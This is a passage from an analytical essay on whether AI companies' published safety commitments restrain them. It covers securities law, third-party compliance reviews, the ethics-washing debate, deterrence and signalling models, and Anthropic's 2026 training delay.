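The rules are strictest for the documents used to sell the shares. If these contain an important false statement, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive anyone. For later statements, such as those in a risk report or an essay by the chief executive, investors generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can also bring a case, without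 having to show that investors lost money.

Courts treat a company's statements of general ideals differently from its specific factual claims. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive left in 2010 over violations of the company's ethics code. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because it regarded the code as aspirational. Massey Energy had made specific claims about its safety record before an explosion killed 29 people at one of its coal mines in 2010. Its shareholders sued, a judge let the case proceed, and the company settled for $265 million. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the securities regulator's charges that, after two 737 MAX crashes, it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

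Anthropic's new rule about waiting 14 days before using an advanced model for research shows when a published promise might be enforceable. Breaking the rule later wouldn't by itself make the original promise fraudulent, since companies may change their minds. The promise would be misleading if managers never intended to keep it. If Anthropic told investors that it had kept the rule when it hadn't, that would be a false statement of fact, and shareholders could sue if the share price fell when the truth came out.

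A statement can also mislead by leaving something out. In August, before its listing, Anthropic announced that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its work. A listed company making the same statement would have to consider whether investors needed to know that its private estimate was just under a twofold speedup.

Shareholders can therefore make a company tell the truth about safety more easily than they can make it operate safely. They are also a poor substitute for enforcement by the public, because they lose money when a danger becomes known rather than when it arises, and a hospital harmed by a misused model gets nothing from their settlement. Vague ideals carry less legal risk than exact claims, so Anthropic's lawyers now have another reason to prefer vague language. Unlike the Midas Project, however, shareholders don't have to persuade an attorney general to act for them.

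### The case for compliance reviews

These routes all work badly if nobody outside the company knows whether it kept its promise. Homewood and colleagues propose a third-party compliance review, in which an independent firm would check whether a company follows its own safety framework. This job is narrower than that of the embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, who mostly study how dangerous the models are. The compliance reviewer would not judge whether the framework is adequate.

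Such a review would help people inside the company as well as outside it, because staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. It would also help rivals. OpenAI allows itself to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and a credible review could show that the competitor had kept its safeguards in place.

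Homewood and colleagues set out several designs for an outside review. In the simplest, a large accounting firm reads the company's public documents and organisation charts, and the company discloses only that a review took place. A more ambitious version adds a specialist in AI testing, internal reports and staff interviews, and delays certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas. The most thorough version also examines codebases and monitoring systems. The simplest design would be cheap but nearly useless, because it relies mainly on evidence outsiders already have and doesn't delay anything.

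The main drawback of a deeper review is the security risk. A reviewer who sees how a company protects its model weights could leak the details or have them stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviews also take up the time of managers, lawyers and safety staff, and employees may become more careful about what they write down if they expect an outsider to read it. A mistaken approval could be worse than no review because it would make everyone feel safer than they should.

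For the largest developers, the benefits of review seem to outweigh these drawbacks. A reviewer working at OpenAI in February could have read the Safety Advisory Group's reasons for deciding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy and, before the launch, asked staff what the disputed sentence meant. But Gallagher is right that a review can't make up for a weak framework.

Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months in their two more demanding designs, but a company could release a dozen models between reviews. A yearly review could still cover the parts that change slowly, such as security and reporting channels. A shorter check before the first release at each new capability threshold would suit the rest, and would have covered both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra.

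## Telling accountability from ethics messaging

A compliance review can establish whether a company kept a promise, but not whether the promise was demanding. Critics have long suspected that technology companies publish ethical commitments mainly to look responsible and avoid stricter rules. This suspicion is hard to test because sincere and cynical companies can publish identical commitments.

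### The ethics-washing argument

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was one of 52 members of the expert group that drafted the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. By his count, only four were ethicists. His task was to propose red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), he recounted that the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, gently asked him to drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry members then insisted on removing the term "red lines", and the final text used "critical concerns" instead. He concluded from this experience that industry cultivates ethical debate to gain time, distract the public and delay regulation.

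Ben Wagner worried about ethics replacing law. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), he argued that companies and governments present ethics as the soft alternative when they can't or won't regulate. A company can also go "ethics shopping" among the many available frameworks for one that suits it. Wagner left room for voluntary ethics but wanted it to meet conditions, including independent oversight, openness about how the company makes decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

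The EU's AI Act later prohibited social scoring, one of the uses Metzinger had wanted to rule out, though it doesn't cover military systems. The ethics debate therefore didn't prevent regulation, but nobody can tell whether it delayed the law.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted much of this criticism but warned against taking it too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she used "ethics bashing" to mean dismissing all ethical argument as public relations, or as a poor substitute for law and politics. People need moral reasoning to decide what a law should require and to explain what is wrong with a company's code. Green and Pham (2021), introducing *Technology Ethics in Action*, describe her position as a middle ground between washing and bashing. Her point is a good one, because anyone who objects to Meta's chatbot standards on behalf of children is making an ethical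 argument.

### Whether empty statements can lead to action

In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies about what had made their employers take responsible AI more seriously. Two of them said that even statements made for show can be useful because they can lead to substance. One said that "the performative-ness of it actually does open space for more performance of it".

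Other interviews suggest how this might happen. When a chief executive wrote to staff about rigour and quality, an employee could present responsible AI work as what the letter had asked for. One organisation tried to live up to a public ethics award it had won. A practitioner said that some executives avoid responsible AI work because they don't want to set a precedent that others will hold them to, which implies they expect precedents to constrain them somewhat.

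Wang and colleagues add two conditions. The public must not reward companies for empty statements or punish them too harshly for honest attempts that fail. Neither condition holds reliably. One interviewee's company was working on responsible AI but kept quiet about it for fear of bad publicity. Another said companies could get away with very little because "no one agrees on what's enough".

Two interviewees out of 16 is thin support, and the paper doesn't trace any particular statement to a change in conduct. Two of its three authors also worked for a company in the responsible AI business. But the idea is plausible, and the management scholars Lars Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen proposed something similar about corporate responsibility in general in 2013. They argued that a company that engages in "aspirational talk", describing itself as better than it is, may feel pressure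 to live up to that description.

### How OpenAI writes about ethics and safety

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of its website, along with 30 publications that mentioned ethics. They counted how often words belonging to 75 concepts appeared each year, used software to group phrases into topics, and read the passages that contained "ethics" or a related word.

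Only 16 of the OpenAI web articles (3.8%) mentioned ethics by name, 11 of them just once. In 2024 the website had seven mentions of ethics, 386 of risk and 687 of safety. The article that mentioned ethics most announced a new compliance chief, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them discussed ethics by name. The word was more common in the company's research publications, where 31 of 180 used it. Two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

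Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, which gave technical staff more authority and pushed questions of justice aside. They also conclude that this amounts to significant ethics washing. Their word counts support the first conclusion better than the second, because ethics washing usually means using ethical language for show, and OpenAI hardly used such language. The company may have used the word "safety" for show instead, but counting words can't establish whether it tested its models properly. Counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. For example, mentions of "policy" jumped in 2017 because AI researchers use that word for the rule by which a program chooses its actions.

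The change in vocabulary may even have made OpenAI easier to criticise, since a safety framework is more specific than a promise to "uphold the highest ethical standards", a phrase from one of the articles. But a company can keep all its promises about catastrophic risk without having promised anything about fairness or people's jobs.

### When a promise restrains a company

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people deciding whether to commit a crime weigh the gain against the chance and the size of the punishment. The same reasoning gives a simple model of a published promise. A company that cares only about money will keep the promise when

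chance that someone finds a breach × loss if they do > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose a company could earn an extra $500 million by launching a model without the safeguards it promised, but would lose $1 billion in customers, fines and legal costs if anyone found out. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $200 million, so the company gains an average of $300 million by breaking its promise. With a 60% chance, the expected loss is $600 million, so the company does $100 million better by keeping it. It breaks even at 50%. If the chance of discovery stayed at 20%, the loss would have to exceed $2.5 billion to make keeping the promise more profitable.

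Legal penalties alone would seldom be enough to restrain the company in this example. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not outweigh a gain of $500 million, even if discovery were certain. A European fine of $600 million would do so only if the chance of paying it were above 83%. Most of the restraint would have to come from customers, investors and staff.

A high chance of discovery doesn't deter a company if it would lose little, as Mistral did when it published no safety framework. A use ban on a classified network is also weak because a breach is unlikely to be discovered, even though the scandal could be very damaging.

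In the formula, doubling the chance of discovery has the same effect as doubling the loss, which may be wrong. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of crime research concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. If executives respond the same way, embedded assessors would deter them more than larger fines would.

A company can also avoid the calculation by rewriting its promise. If public criticism of the change would cost the company in the example $100 million, it would do better to rewrite the promise than to keep it or break it secretly, and better detection wouldn't change that. Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause, so there was no breach for an inspector to find.

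### Why a free statement proves little

Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $300 million to an AI company, and publishing a page of principles costs nothing. A sincere company will publish one, and so will a company that plans to ignore it, because it gets the reputation for free. A reader therefore can't tell from the page which kind of company wrote it.

Michael Spence explained in a 1973 paper on job markets that a signal separates sincere parties from insincere ones only if sending it is less of a burden for the sincere. Spending a lot of money isn't enough, since an advertising campaign costs a sincere company and an insincere one the same.

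A precise promise can distinguish a company that intends to keep it from one that doesn't, even if publishing it costs nothing, because only the second company expects to lose money over a breach. Suppose the promise earns a company a reputation worth $300 million, and being caught breaking it would lose the company $1 billion. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected loss is $200 million, so a company that plans to break the promise still gains by making it. If the chance is 60%, the expected loss is $600 million, and that company would do better to promise nothing. If the wording is vague, nobody can prove a breach, so neither company expects a loss and the promise no longer distinguishes them.

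### What the model leaves out

The figures in these examples are invented, and no company could calculate the real ones with much confidence. The model also assumes that a company makes decisions as a single calculating person would, but the manager who gains from an early launch may have left by the time anyone discovers the breach. And the model includes only the company's own losses, so a promise might fail to restrain the company even when a breach would cause other people far more than $1 billion in damage.

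Leaders' convictions can outweigh the calculation. Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's demand partly because they thought mass surveillance was wrong, and harsher consequences might not have changed their minds. But conviction can also lead a chief executive to break a safety promise with a clear conscience, because they believe the world will be in danger if a careless rival takes the lead.

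Staff loyalty also matters, partly because employees learn of breaches that outsiders never discover. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and his account flatters the company, but AI researchers are scarce enough that the effect could be real. A company that deceived its staff might lose some of them even if the public never found out.

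### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed 15.86% higher, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). A delay that seems costly may therefore fail to distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one, because an insincere company would also have a strong reason to announce a delay if doing so raised its value.

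The share price is weak evidence about the delay, however, because other news came out that day. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributed the rise to rumours of unexpectedly strong sales in November. In South Korea, 정's *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026) reported the view that the safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic, but also pointed to bargain hunting after the shares fell below their issue price a week earlier. The shares had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

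The delay is also unlikely to explain the whole rise, which added about $190 billion to Anthropic's value in one day. Analysts expected revenue of $21.8 billion for the quarter, or about $10 billion over the six-week delay, so the rise was roughly 19 times the revenue expected in that period.

Some investors may have already known about the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the prospectus for the share sale disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect a new model's weights. If this was the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it before it had a share price to raise. Either way, whether an act is sincere depends on what managers expected when they chose it, and few would have expected a 16% gain.

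There is better evidence that Anthropic gave something up for safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several of its most senior model development leaders. Its pause in releases also delayed some launches. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures might slow it down against competitors and affect its revenue. Companies have legal reasons to be careful in a prospectus, so the warning is more credible there than it would be in an essay.

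The six-week delay may have slowed Anthropic by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. The estimate concerns danger rather than profit, but a company that continues almost all its research probably also keeps most of its lead.

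Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Nolan reported that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared shortly before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. If the company hoped to win these critics over, it had limited success. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the 14-day research wait announced with the delay was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

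The delay probably hurt Anthropic, though less than Amodei implied. The most convincing evidence is the move of senior researchers, because their old teams go without their work every week, whatever the public thinks of the announcement. January should be a harder test, because extending the delay while rivals were launching new models would be much more difficult to explain as publicity.

### Five questions for a published commitment

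Outsiders can't observe sincerity, but they can examine how a company has set up its commitment. Five questions cover most of what matters.

1. Could the company break it? If no conduct would count as a breach, the commitment restrains nothing.
2. Can someone outside the launch team refuse? People who have spent months preparing a product are badly placed to stop it.
3. Did the company record its reasons beforehand? It can adapt reasons written afterwards to fit any decision.
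4. Can outsiders check? Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".
5. Does a breach cost anything?

The answers to the last two questions give a rough idea of two quantities in the model, the chance of discovery and the loss. A commitment that did well on all five questions would also come close to meeting Bovens's definition of accountability.

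| Commitment | Breakable? | Refusal from outside the team? | Reasons recorded first? | Outsiders can check? | Breach costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: deception can block a launch | Barely, no set score | Yes, chief executive or board | Not publicly | Not for a shelved model | Little |
| OpenAI: halt at the Critical level | Barely, loose wording | Yes, chief executive or board | Yes, mostly unpublished | Partly | Little |
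| Anthropic: 14-day research wait | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Embedded assessors could | If it misleads investors |
| Microsoft: no mass surveillance | Yes | Only if staff report the project | No | Journalists did | Customer lost some services |
| Anthropic: two Pentagon bans | Yes | Yes, for changes to the terms | Yes | No | Only if someone reveals it |

None of the five gets a clear yes in every column. The 14-day wait does fairly well as written, but nobody has seen what Anthropic does when a rival is about to overtake it. The Pentagon bans do badly on checking, yet Anthropic defended them at great expense. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under a commitment that barely restrained the company. A company with bad answers may therefore be sincere, but the public has to rely on the people in charge, who may change their minds or leave.

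A commitment can pass all five tests and still barely constrain a company. For example, a company could promise to publish a system card within 90 days of every launch, let its board block any launch that lacks a plan for one, explain its reasons in advance and agree to pay a fine if the card is late. The company would give up almost nothing by keeping this commitment, because it gains very little from publishing late. Readers should therefore also ask what the company wants to do that the commitment forbids.
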